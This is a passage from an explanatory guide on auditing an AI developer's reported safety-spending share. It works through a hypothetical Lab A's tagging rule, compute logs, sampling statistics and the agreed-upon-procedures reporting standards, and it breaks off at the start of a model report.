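Headcount is easy to understand and can be checked against payroll and personnel records, but it counts a new graduate the same as a research director and ignores how many chips each can use. A share based on headcount also needs a suitable total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That figure covers the whole company, so dividing the number of safety researchers by it would give a lower share than dividing by research staff alone.

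The choice of unit makes a large difference at Lab A. Suppose its $4,000 million consists of $3,200 million for computing, $600 million for 1,200 research staff, and $200 million for contracts and other costs:

| Unit | Safety | Research and development total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $600 million | $4,000 million | 15% |
| Chip-hours | 200 million | 1,600 million | 12.5% |
| Research staff | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |

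All three percentages are accurate, and a developer that chose its unit after seeing them would be tempted to advertise the 25 percent. Lab A uses dollars because its public claim was about spending. It should still list staff numbers and chip-hours, since a reader who cares mainly about computing would want to know that safety's share of computing is smaller.

### Budgeted, committed or spent

A budgeted figure shows what Lab A intends to spend, so it is the natural one to compare with a promise about future spending. Board minutes and the approved budget support the figure, but they can't show that the safety teams received the money, because managers may move it during the year.

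Commitments are firmer because suppliers can enforce contracts, but the total depends on which agreements are counted. Business Standard reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi puts cloud agreements alone at about $450 billion, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a *New York Times* tally of $807 billion, which includes chips, data centres and agreements that are still conditional. None of these totals separates safety from other uses. A developer that rents computing in bulk may not decide until much later which teams will get it, so its contracts alone are unlikely to support a figure for committed safety spending.

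Actual spending has the best records, because Lab A already needs a payroll to pay its staff and a ledger to prepare its accounts. But "spent" can mean either the cash paid or the expense recognised in the accounts. If Lab A bought $1 billion of chips and spread the cost evenly over five years, the first year's cash figure would be $1 billion and its expense would be $200 million.

Staff costs raise a similar question because AI developers often pay people partly in shares. Epoch AI includes this non-cash pay in its breakdown of three AI companies' expenses. Lab A should include it in safety spending if the $4,000 million total includes it. Otherwise the numerator and denominator would count staff costs differently.

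Lab A uses the expense in its accounts. If it had made a promise in advance, a column for the budget would be worth adding. If Lab A had budgeted $700 million for safety and spent $600 million, the column would show the $100 million shortfall, which the 15 percent doesn't.

### The period and the entity

Classifying a week of computing takes much less work than classifying a year, and may be a sensible place for a developer to start. But research computing can vary a great deal from week to week, so safety's share in one week may differ from its share over the year. For example, a developer's safety teams might use 100 units of computing every week, while its other researchers use 400 units in an ordinary week and 1,900 during a large training run. Safety's share would be 20 percent in an ordinary week and 5 percent during a training run. If the year were split evenly between the two, the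 annual share would be 8 percent.

Anthropic's figure could have the same problem in either direction. One week in July can't show whether the share rises when staff test a model before release, or falls when a large run takes most of the chips. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If the chips stood idle, a delay like that would raise safety's share in those weeks even if the safety teams did no extra work. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate to slow AI development.

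The period ran from Monday 13 July to Monday 20 July 2026, which is seven or eight days depending on whether the last day counts. A schedule should give the start and end times and the time zone, and should split any job that runs across the boundary. Lab A uses its full financial year, which matches its accounts and prevents it from choosing a favourable week after seeing the results.

The entity is the company or group of companies that the figures cover. This choice is hard for some developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five frontier developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are parts of much larger companies. A safety share for Google DeepMind would be calculated from a very different total than one for its parent. Epoch AI also distinguishes the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, because some developers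 rent most of theirs. A list of owned chips would miss much of the computing those developers use for research.

Lab A's schedule covers the company and the subsidiaries in its group accounts, and counts the computing they use, whether rented or owned. Lab A has to remove payments between these companies. If it pays a subsidiary $10 million for safety tests and the subsidiary spends the money on staff, including both the contract and the salaries would count the same $10 million twice.

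### What goes above and below the line

News reports of Anthropic's estimate show how easily a percentage's denominator can become unclear. Besides the 6 percent, Anthropic gave a figure of 12 percent, which Infobae and Business Today both explain as safety's share of the computing behind AI-driven research, in which AI agents do much of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research computing, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring".

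The explanation in Infobae and Business Today is probably right, because the two accounts are separate and Ghaffary, who gives a range, also treats both figures as safety shares. But Ghaffary's wording leaves out that the shares are of research and development computing, not all computing. If research used half of a company's computing, 6 percent of research computing would be 3 percent of the total. "Safety monitoring" is also narrower than the work Anthropic meant, which Infobae lists as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model).

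Those labels are still too broad for a schedule. Evaluations include tests of whether a model would help someone make a weapon, which most people would call safety work, and tests of whether it writes better software than the last version, which most people would call product development. Business Today reports that Anthropic describes its estimates as conservative, which suggests that Anthropic left out some doubtful cases. A practitioner would need the rule it used to decide which cases to leave out.

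Some safety costs fall outside research. For example, many developers run automatic checks on customers' requests to their models to catch misuse. Suppose Lab A spent $200 million on such checks and added it to its $600 million of safety spending. If it left the $4,000 million total unchanged, the share would rise to 20 percent. But the checks aren't part of research spending, so the total would have to rise to $4,200 million, and the correct share would be about 19 percent. Lab A leaves the checks out of both figures, which is reasonable for a claim about research as long as the schedule makes the omission clear.

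Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, doesn't appear to solve the problem, since safety is not among the main costs that news outlets have reported from it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

The 6 percent applies only to research computing and comes from a sample week after the half-year had ended, while the $8.95 billion also covers the cost of running Claude for customers. Multiplying the two gives about $540 million, but that is not a sound estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety computing in those six months. Anthropic plans a separate report on progress towards its public-benefit mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, and a proper safety schedule would fit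 well there.

### A log of all computing work

The best existing design for the computing records comes from a proposal to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to limit the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable, and to prove that they have done so. Each company would keep a database that accounts for all the computing it uses. Every entry would give the hours of chip use, the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

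| Kind of work | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to any jobs or agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; amount of text processed; transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping one; whether the exchange feeds into training |
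| Running models for the company's own staff | The internal access key | Model; amount of text processed; transcript where the company may keep one; link to any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; amount of text processed; transcript where the company may keep one; link to the work it monitors |

The links matter because AI agents now start some jobs themselves. Business Today reported that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If an agent working on a safety project launches fifty more jobs, the log needs to connect them to that project. Otherwise, a practitioner would find fifty jobs owned by a software program, with no indication of their purpose.

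After logging the work, a company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. It would also estimate how much capacity stood idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. Idle capacity also affects dollar figures. If 7 percent of the $400 million that Lab A charges to safety jobs covers idle chips, the chips that did the work cost $372 million. Lab A can use either figure, but it has to treat idle chips the same way in the total used to calculate the safety share.

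Each company would sort the logged work into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so human-feedback training would count. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. For their purpose, the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with computing labelled as non-capabilities.

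Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that lets reasonable experts agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it advances AI. They would also rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it partly because they think companies should be able to use their remaining computing power to improve safety.

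Westover and Sheffield's cautious approach makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but the work left over is a poor measure of safety. It leaves out safety research that also makes models more useful. It can also include work that has little to do with safety, since they would count some narrow product development as non-capabilities work. Lab A could adopt their log without their classification.

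Companies would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection depending on how much computing it used. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move it to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

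A third-party auditor would check each disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. They estimated this figure for a proposed system rather than measuring it in an audit.

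Even if the estimate of a 6 percent error is right, that may not be accurate enough for a safety share. In Dean and Larsen's invented examples, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. An auditor could tell those apart with an error of six percentage points. But non-capabilities research takes only 4 percent of all computing in the first example, so the error would be larger than the amount being measured. If the error is instead 6 percent of each figure, the problem is much smaller, because a 4 percent share would be measured as roughly 3.8 to 4.2 percent.

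### Lab A's tagging rule

Lab A needs a rule that a practitioner can apply without deciding what safety is, so it counts a computing job as safety if the job's project code was on an approved safety list when the job began. A project code is the label the finance team uses to identify which project to charge. The practitioner needs only the code and start time from the job log, and a copy of the list as it stood at that time. Two practitioners with the same records should classify all 20,000 safety jobs the same way.

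The rule gives definite answers in awkward cases, though some of them look odd:

- A job starts on 3 March and Lab A adds its project code to the list on 5 March. The job doesn't count, even if the research was about safety from the start.
- A job starts on 30 June and runs for three weeks. Lab A removes its code from the list on 1 July. The whole job counts.
- An engineer uses a listed code for a job that improves a customer product. The job counts, because the rule depends on the code and not on the work.
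- An agent starts a job without a code. The job doesn't count, unless Lab A's written rule lets it take the code of the project that launched the agent. Lab A includes such a provision and keeps the links in its log to support it.

The rule's main strength is that it fixes a job's label at the start. Otherwise, Lab A could reach December with a share of 13 percent, look through the year's jobs for any with some safety benefit, and relabel enough of them to reach 15. The rule prevents this only if Lab A keeps every dated version of the list and the system records any change to a job's code or start time. A spreadsheet that an employee can overwrite without a trace would not be enough.

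The rule doesn't stop Lab A from listing a very broad project in January. A code called "model behaviour" might cover both research into deception and work to make a chatbot's tone friendlier. Lab A could reduce the problem by giving each project a narrower code and having someone outside the safety and product teams approve the list. It could also publish a short description of every listed project. Outside researchers, who can't inspect 20,000 jobs, could read a few dozen descriptions and say which projects they would leave out.

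Lab A uses the same list for staff and contracts. An employee counts as safety staff in any month when personnel records place them in a team with a listed code, and Lab A includes all of their pay for that month. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate how they divided their time, but this method misstates safety spending when people work outside their team's usual field. A contract counts if its purchase order, the document Lab A issued to order the work, had a listed code on the day Lab A signed it.

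### Lab A's schedule

With those choices made, the schedule fits in a small table:

| Line | Item | Quantity | Amount | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety staff | 300 people | $150 million | Payroll, personnel records and the dated safety lists |
| 2 | Safety computing | 20,000 jobs | $400 million | Job log, dated safety lists and the calculation of the internal price |
| 3 | Outside safety contracts | | $50 million | Contracts, purchase orders, invoices and the dated safety lists |
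| 4 | Total safety spending (lines 1 to 3) | | $600 million | The lines above |
| 5 | Total research and development spending | | $4,000 million | General ledger |
| 6 | Safety share (line 4 divided by line 5) | | 15% | The lines above |

The notes to the schedule are as important as the numbers. They state that the amounts are expenses in Lab A's accounts for the full financial year, cover the company and its subsidiaries, and include pay in shares. They also state that both totals leave out the cost of checking customers' use for harm. They give the full tagging rule, the internal price of a chip-hour, and the method for sharing out the cost of idle chips.

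Lab A should attach a list of the individual items behind each of the first three lines. For computing, the list would show each job's identifier, project code, start and end times, chip type, chip-hours and cost. The 20,000 jobs cost $20,000 each on average, but a practitioner who had only the total could not tell whether a few training runs accounted for most of the $400 million.

The practitioner also needs records that include the work Lab A did not label as safety. With only a list of the 20,000 safety jobs, the practitioner could check whether those jobs meet the rule, but not whether Lab A left out others that do. The full job log would let the practitioner look for omitted jobs, and would help check whether the computing in the $4,000 million total is complete. Lab A should therefore save a copy of the full log at the end of the year, before anyone prepares the schedule from it.

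## Writing the procedures, selecting items and recording exceptions

Once Lab A has drawn up its schedule and saved the job log, it has to agree with the practitioner on the procedures to perform on them. The wording has to be specific enough for a reader to tell what the practitioner did and for a second practitioner to repeat it. The obvious first drafts of procedures for safety spending aren't specific enough.

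### Which verbs to use

The IAASB lists eight verbs that may be acceptable in a procedure: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. Some have a narrower meaning in accounting than in ordinary speech. To agree a figure means to check that it is the same in two records, for example that an employee's pay in the schedule matches the payroll. To trace an item means to follow it from one record to another, for example from an invoice to the bank statement that shows the payment.

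The IAASB has doubts about "discuss", "evaluate", "test", "analyze" and "examine" unless the procedure specifies what the practitioner will do and how much of it. It also warns against "certify" and "verify", which can sound like an opinion, and against "material" and "significant", which people interpret differently. The PCAOB's AT 201 rules out "check", "test" and "general review" unless the procedure defines them.

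Accountants don't entirely agree about using "verify". One of the PCAOB's model procedures is to verify that a calculated rate of return agrees with the percentage in a schedule, and there the word can only mean comparing two numbers. The IAASB objects to findings that begin "we verify". *Agreed-Upon Procedures* (Loh and Tan, 2014), written under an older Singapore standard, advises accountants to keep the word out of these reports because it usually conveys some assurance. Lab A can write "compare" instead without losing anything.

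A procedure can be vague even when its verb is precise. "Compare safety jobs with the approved list" doesn't specify how many jobs to compare, who picks them or which version of the list to use. *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020), a guide from IFAC, the accountancy profession's global federation, notes that a procedure to agree spending to supporting documents would need to specify which documents. CAMICO warns that vague descriptions let readers infer a wider scope than the practitioner covered. A reader of "we compared safety jobs with the approved list" could easily assume that the practitioner compared all 20,000 jobs.

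"Inquire" is the easiest of the eight to misuse. A practitioner could ask Lab A's head of safety whether a project is safety research and report that the answer was yes. Another practitioner would probably get the same answer, but readers would learn only what Lab A already claims. Inquiry is more useful for facts that no document records, such as which employees can change a project code.

### Rewriting three bad procedures

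The largest line on Lab A's schedule is a cost allocation, which charges safety jobs $2 for each chip-hour. Lab A's finance team might well begin with a procedure to review cost allocations, so it would be starting from the IAASB's example of a bad procedure.

| First draft | What is wrong with it | Rewritten procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Review computing cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable. | "Review" suggests assurance, and "reasonable" has no fixed meaning. | For each selected job, multiply the chip-hours in the job log by the $2 price in the notes to the schedule. Compare the result with the job's cost in the schedule's job list and report every difference over $1. |
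| Verify that the project is safety research. | "Verify" suggests an opinion, and experts disagree about what counts as safety research. | Compare the job's project code with the approved safety list as it stood when the job began. Report every job whose code was not on the list. |
| Test significant safety contracts for proper payment. | "Test", "significant" and "proper" could each mean several things. | For every contract over $1 million, compare the supplier and amount in the schedule with the signed contract, and trace the payments to Lab A's bank statements. Report every difference. |

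Each rewritten procedure tests less than the draft did. Multiplying chip-hours by $2 can show that Lab A applied its price consistently, but not that the price is fair. If readers care about the price, the parties can add a procedure to compare the $2 with the price per chip-hour on Lab A's three largest cloud invoices. If the report listed invoice prices of $1.70, $1.85 and $1.90, readers could decide for themselves whether Lab A had charged its safety teams too much.

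The practitioner can also report the project's published description and the date somebody approved the project code, and leave outside researchers to judge whether the work is really safety research.

### Lab A's programme and results

The programme below covers all three kinds of safety spending and the total. Accountants already do similar work on research grants. In one of IFAC's sample engagements, the practitioner compares a project's spending with documents and bank statements, and its staff time with timesheets.

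| | Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree total research and development spending in the schedule to the general ledger. | Both showed $4,000 million. No exceptions. |
| 2 | Add up the lists behind the staff, computing and contract lines and compare the totals with the schedule. Divide total safety spending by total research and development spending and compare the result with the stated share. | The lists came to $150 million, $400 million and $50 million. The share came to 15.0 percent. No exceptions. |
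| 3 | Select 30 of the 300 safety staff at random. Agree their pay to the payroll, and their team code for each month to personnel records and the approved safety list. | No exceptions. |
| 4 | Select 40 of the 20,000 safety jobs at random. Agree each job's project code to the approved safety list as it stood when the job began. | 38 jobs had an approved code. Two jobs, which cost $90,000 together, did not. |
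| 5 | Agree all 12 contracts over $1 million, which total $44 million, to signed contracts and records of payment. | No exceptions. |

The practitioner or the firm's staff must perform these procedures. Under AT 201, a client's employees may prepare schedules and gather data, but their checks don't count as the practitioner's. Lab A's engineers could therefore export the job log. Loh and Tan suggest that practitioners consider whether internally generated information is reliable before using it. The practitioner could watch the export and compare its row count with the system's.

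Procedure 5 does not check whether contracts meet Lab A's tagging rule. The rule counts a contract as safety only if its purchase order had a listed code, and no procedure in the programme compares the purchase orders with the list. A contract to refurbish an office would pass if Lab A had signed it and paid the bill. Adding the comparison would take an hour or two for 12 contracts.

For procedure 4, the practitioner should list the two jobs with their identifiers, start times, costs and any codes. The PCAOB's examples of bad findings include statements that codes "appeared to comply" with documents, that one figure "approximated" another, and that nothing came to the practitioner's attention. Readers can't tell from such statements what the practitioner saw.

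Lab A will probably want to explain the exceptions, perhaps by saying that an administrator approved the project two days late. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the amounts paid on 26 of 37 contracts differ from the contract amounts, and management attributes every difference to a 1 percent rise in sales tax. The practitioner accurately reports this as management's explanation without adopting it, but the parties could also have agreed a procedure to recalculate the tax on each contract. For Lab A, the practitioner could compare the explanation with the dated versions of the safety list.

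The exception stays in the report even if Lab A explains or corrects it. If Lab A takes the two jobs out of its schedule, safety spending falls from $600 million to $599.91 million and the share stays at 15.0 percent. The practitioner still reports that 2 of the 40 jobs had no approved code, because other jobs may also lack one.

### What 40 random jobs can show

Suppose that 5 percent of Lab A's safety jobs, or 1,000 of them, were mislabelled, meaning that they had no approved code. Each random draw would then have a 95 percent chance of picking a correctly labelled job. The practitioner would have about a 13 percent chance (0.95^40) of picking 40 correctly labelled jobs and reporting no exceptions.

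A reader can also calculate how high the error rate could be before a sample with no exceptions became implausible. If *p* is the share of jobs that are mislabelled, the chance of no exceptions in 40 draws is (1 − *p*)^40. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 7.2 percent and smaller when *p* is higher, so 7.2 percent is the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the error rate.

Lab A's sample had two exceptions, so the reader needs the error rate at which a sample would have two or fewer only 5 percent of the time. That means solving

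(1 − *p*)^40 + 40*p*(1 − *p*)^39 + 780*p*²(1 − *p*)^38 = 0.05

where the three terms are the chances of no exceptions, one and two, and 780 is the number of ways to choose two jobs from 40. The answer is about 14.9 percent.

| Exceptions among 40 jobs | Error rate in the sample | 95% upper limit for the whole list | Limit as a number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.2% | about 1,440 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% | about 2,260 |
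| 2 | 5% | 14.9% | about 2,980 |

The best single estimate from Lab A's sample is 1,000 mislabelled jobs, but the true number could plausibly be as low as about 200 or close to 3,000. A larger sample would narrow the range. A sample of 59 jobs with no exceptions would lower the upper limit on the share of mislabelled jobs to 5 percent, and a sample of 299 with no exceptions would lower it to 1 percent.

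The practitioner may not need a sample for this check. The job log and the safety list are both data, so a short program could compare all 20,000 codes with the list, and the finding would be an exact count. Sampling makes more sense where somebody has to read each item, such as a contract or a training job's configuration file.

The reader has to draw all of these inferences. The practitioner finds only that 2 of 40 jobs had no approved code, because a statement about the other 19,960 would be a conclusion, which this kind of engagement excludes. The PCAOB does let a practitioner add an explanation of sampling risk, the risk that a sample misrepresents the list it came from. To do the arithmetic, readers need to know the size of the list, how many items the practitioner selected and how the practitioner selected them.

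The percentages above also depend on random selection. They would not hold if Lab A chose the 40 jobs or the practitioner took the first 40 on the list. The practitioner should have software draw the jobs after Lab A has fixed the list, and record the draw so that another practitioner could reproduce it. In one of the PCAOB's model reports, the practitioner starts at the eighth customer account and takes every fifteenth after it. A fixed interval can work about as well as random draws if the starting point is random, but a job log may contain repeating patterns, so taking every 500th job could keep selecting the same nightly test.

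### From jobs to dollars

The upper limit of 14.9 percent is a share of jobs, not dollars, so its effect on Lab A's safety share depends on how much the mislabelled jobs cost. If they cost the same on average as the rest, about $60 million of computing would lack an approved code. The safety share would then be 13.5 percent, still above the 12 percent that the investor's contract requires. But the two mislabelled jobs in the sample cost an average of $45,000 each, compared with $20,000 for safety jobs as a whole. If all 2,980 mislabelled jobs at the upper limit cost $45,000, the unsupported amount would be $134 million and the safety share would be 11.6 percent, which would breach the contract. Two jobs are far too few to establish what mislabelled jobs usually cost, so an investor who cared about the 12 percent requirement would have good reason to ask for more work.

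A few very large jobs would make the sample even less informative about dollars. Suppose 20 training runs cost $10 million each and account for half of the $400 million. A random sample of 40 jobs would miss all 20 about 96 percent of the time. The practitioner could avoid this by checking every job over $1 million and sampling the rest, or by giving expensive jobs a higher chance of selection, as Dean and Larsen suggest for the projects that companies would describe in public. Reporting how much the selected jobs cost would also help. The PCAOB's model report does this for customer accounts, stating that the 50 selected made up 9.8 percent of the total amount.

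The staff sample is smaller but covers a larger share of its list. Finding no exceptions among 30 of the 300 people gives a 95 percent upper limit of 27 people with exceptions, or 9 percent of the list. The 12 contracts need no such calculation because the practitioner looked at every contract over $1 million. These contracts make up 88 percent of contract spending, and nobody checked the other $6 million.

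### Looking for costs that are missing from the total

The 40 jobs all came from the safety list, so checking them can't reveal research costs that Lab A left out of the $4,000 million total.

Suppose Lab A had mistakenly recorded a $1,000 million training run as a cost of serving customers. Its correct research and development spending would be $5,000 million and its safety share 12 percent. All five procedures could still produce the same findings. The safety jobs would have the same codes, the division would still give 15 percent, and the schedule's total would still agree with the ledger, because both would contain the same mistake.

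A practitioner can find wrongly included items by tracing entries in the schedule back to the supporting records. Finding omitted items requires starting from records outside the schedule and checking whether they appear in it. Accountants call this choice of starting point the direction of testing. A developer that wants to report a high safety share has a reason to overstate safety spending and understate the total, so the practitioner should test safety spending from the schedule and the total from outside records.

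Lab A would first have to say in the notes to its schedule which costs belong in research and development. If it states that every training job does, along with the pay of everyone with a research job title, the practitioner could look for missing costs as follows:

- **Chips:** compare the chip-hours on cloud suppliers' invoices and in Lab A's data-centre records with the chip-hours in the full job log, including idle time, and report the difference.
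- **Training jobs:** identify every training job in the full log that cost over $1 million and is not in the $4,000 million, and report its cost and the ledger account that Lab A charged.
- **Staff:** identify everyone on the payroll with a research job title whose pay is not in the total, and report their number and combined pay.
- **Late bills:** inspect every invoice over $1 million that Lab A paid in the two months after the year ended, and report any for the year's research that is not in the total.

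These procedures cover every large item because leaving out a single $500 million training run would raise the safety share from 13.3 percent to 15 percent, and a random sample of 40 jobs would almost certainly miss it. In a similar IFAC example on timing, the practitioner takes the last five orders of one year and the first five of the next and checks that each is in the correct year. Lab A's practitioner could do the same with the largest jobs that ran around the year end.

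The search depends partly on records that Lab A controls. If somebody labelled a training job as customer service in the log, the chip-hours would still match the invoices and the search for training jobs would miss it. An AI researcher working for the practitioner could help by inspecting the largest customer-service jobs for specific signs of training, such as saving a new version of a model.

### Thresholds for exceptions

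Exchange rates and rounding might cause differences of a few cents in hundreds of Lab A's job costs, and listing them all would make the two jobs that matter hard to find. The IAASB therefore lets the parties set a threshold below which a difference isn't an exception, as long as the engagement terms include it in the description of the procedure. Under AT 201, the practitioner reports every finding unless the specified parties agree on a limit, and the report must describe that limit. Under SSAE 19, according to Journal of Accountancy, the engaging party sets the threshold and the practitioner agrees to apply it.

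When Lab A is the engaging party, it therefore proposes how large an error in its own figures must be before the practitioner reports it. Suppose it suggested ignoring exceptions on jobs that cost less than $100,000. The two mislabelled jobs cost $90,000 together, so both would fall below the threshold and the practitioner would report no exceptions. The average safety job costs only $20,000, so the practitioner would ignore errors on most of the jobs listed.

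A threshold for reporting exceptions makes sense for differences between amounts, but not for a missing code. The parties should consider how much the differences below the threshold could add up to. With an allowance of $1,000 per job, 20,000 jobs could leave as much as $20 million unreported, or half a percentage point of the safety share. Also limiting the total difference would prevent that.

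The IAASB's two model reports use the same 37 contracts with different thresholds. In one, the practitioner reports any difference between the contract and the payment, and in the other, only differences of more than $100. A threshold is meant to exclude only trivial amounts, and the $100 threshold would have done that. It would probably not have hidden the sales tax differences, because 1 percent of a contract over $25,000 is more than $250.

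Rounding has the same effect as a threshold. If the schedule gives the share to the nearest whole percent, any safety spending from $580 million to just under $620 million rounds to 15 percent. Procedure 2 is stricter because it reports the share to one decimal place.

### Written representations

The practitioner may ask Lab A for a signed letter covering facts that are hard to establish from records. Lab A could usefully state that the saved log covers every chip the company used, that nobody altered a project code after the job began, and that it has disclosed everything it knows that contradicts the schedule. The PCAOB suggests the last of these statements. A practitioner who has relied on an inquiry can also ask for the answer in writing.

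The standards differ on whether the practitioner must ask for written representations. The IAASB requires the practitioner only to consider asking. In the United States, the engaging party must provide them, and the practitioner considers also asking the responsible party if that is someone else, as the accounting firm RSM explains in its answers to the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). If an investor hired the practitioner, the letter that mattered most, from Lab A, would therefore be optional. The IAASB suggests including a request for the responsible party's letter in the agreed procedures, so that the report would show whether Lab A had signed.

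RSM reads the AICPA's separate section on compliance with specified requirements as requiring a letter from the management of the company under examination as well as one from the engaging party. RSM thinks this was probably an oversight when the AICPA changed its rules, and has asked for a single letter from the engaging party. If the investor's engagement came under that section, this change would remove the requirement for a letter from Lab A, which knows far more about its own logs than the investor does. The AICPA proposed amendments to its agreed-upon procedures standard in March 2026, so the wording may change.

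A signed letter makes it riskier for Lab A's managers to lie, but it doesn't show that the log is complete. The practitioner should not substitute it for a check they can perform. A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signed letter. Under AT 201, if Lab A won't provide a representation that the practitioner considers appropriate, the practitioner must disclose this in the report, withdraw, or change to another form of engagement.

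The practitioner may also learn something that the procedures weren't designed to find. Suppose an engineer helping with the job log mentions that Lab A charged a large training run to customer service. AT 201 doesn't require the practitioner to investigate further, but the practitioner must report any matter that significantly contradicts the schedule. The IAASB leaves more to professional judgment and asks the practitioner to decide on an appropriate response when information seems misleading. The PCAOB's rule would serve readers better, and the parties to an engagement under ISRS 4400 could adopt it in their engagement letter.

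### Procedures changed midway

Some changes to the procedures are unavoidable. The practitioner might find that the job log recorded no project codes before March, and agree to use purchase records for the first two months. Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner and the engaging party must then agree amended terms, for example in an updated engagement letter or an addendum. The AICPA's rules are looser. EY explains that the parties must agree on the nature and purpose of the work at the start, but can develop the specific procedures during the engagement. The engaging party has until just before the practitioner issues the report to acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate.

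Lab A could use that freedom to soften an awkward check. Suppose both exceptions turn up among the first 20 jobs. Lab A might propose testing only the remaining 20, comparing the jobs with the current safety list instead of the dated one, or limiting the check to jobs over $100,000. It could give a plausible reason for each change, such as cost, and any of them could remove both exceptions. A practitioner who saw the motive would have to refuse, but motives are often unclear, and the practitioner may want the client's business next year.

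It would be just as misleading if Lab A could ask for up to five samples and have the practitioner report only the best. With 5 percent of jobs mislabelled, this would raise the chance of a clean result from about 13 percent to about 50 percent.

Readers may never learn that a procedure changed. The IAASB says that the practitioner "may" identify procedures that the parties modified or the practitioner could not perform, and explain why, when this is important to intended users. It gives procedures set out in law as an example. AT 201 is stricter when something prevents the practitioner from performing a procedure and the specified parties won't agree to a change. The practitioner must then describe the restriction or withdraw. If the parties do agree, that rule doesn't require disclosure, but the specified parties under AT 201 include every user the report names, so those users would at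 least know about the change. Under SSAE 19, an investor might read about four procedures in Lab A's public report without learning that there was originally a fifth.

The practitioner can deal with this before the work starts, while nobody knows which procedures will produce awkward results. The engagement letter could require the report to list every procedure the parties originally agreed, with the date, and give the reason for any they later changed or dropped. It could also require the practitioner to report any results obtained under a procedure before the parties dropped it. Lab A could still drop the computing check after two bad jobs, but the report would include both jobs and Lab A's reason for stopping.

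## Writing the report and deciding who may use it

After finishing the procedures, the practitioner must report that two jobs had no approved code and that several comparisons found no differences, without leading readers to think the report endorses Lab A's 15 percent figure. The standards supply much of the wording, but the practitioner and Lab A must decide who may use the report and what Lab A may say about it.

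### What the report must contain

Paragraph 30 of ISRS 4400 requires the report to include 18 items. Some are formalities, such as the title, signature and date. The date can't be earlier than the day the practitioner finished the procedures and determined the findings. The table compares the more important items with the AICPA's rules in AT-C 215, as Journal of Accountancy and EY describe them.

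| Content | ISRS 4400 | AT-C 215 | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject matter and who is responsible for it | Required | Required | Thinking that the practitioner produced the figures |
| The purpose, and a statement that the report may not suit any other | Required | Required | Using a payroll comparison to judge whether Lab A's models are safe |
| The engaging party's acknowledgement that the procedures suit the purpose | Required | Required | Thinking that the practitioner alone chose the checks |
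| A statement that the practitioner gives no opinion or conclusion | Required | Required | Taking a list of clean findings for approval |
| A statement that the practitioner makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate (ISRS 4400) or sufficient (AT-C 215) | Required | Optional | Assuming that an accountant thought the checks were enough |
| A warning that further procedures might have revealed other matters | Required | Appears in the example report | Assuming that there are no other problems |
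| A warning that the procedures may not meet every user's needs | Not required | Required | Assuming that somebody chose the checks with this reader in mind |
| Independence | Whether any requirements applied, and which | The practitioner must be independent of the responsible party | Assuming that a practitioner with ties to Lab A has none |
| Each procedure and its findings, with any exceptions | Required | Required | Having to trust somebody else's account of the results |

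The statement about appropriateness keeps readers from treating a practitioner's acceptance of the work as approval of the procedures. It is consistent with the rules on accepting the work, which require a practitioner to refuse procedures they know to be unsuitable. Knowing of no reason to refuse does not show that the procedures are the best ones, or even good ones.

A practitioner who used an AI researcher to read training files may say so in the report, but the wording must not suggest that the researcher's involvement makes the practitioner less responsible for the findings. If the practitioner also advised Lab A to improve its records, that advice has to be clearly separate from the report.

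### A model report for Lab A

This model report follows ISRS 4400 and adds the AICPA's warning to users, which the international standard neither requires nor forbids. Lab A is the engaging party, and the practitioner has agreed to meet independence requirements. The tagging rule appears beside the findings so readers can see what "safety" means for each line.

> **Agreed-upon procedures report on Lab A's schedule of safety spending**
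>
> To the board of Lab A
>
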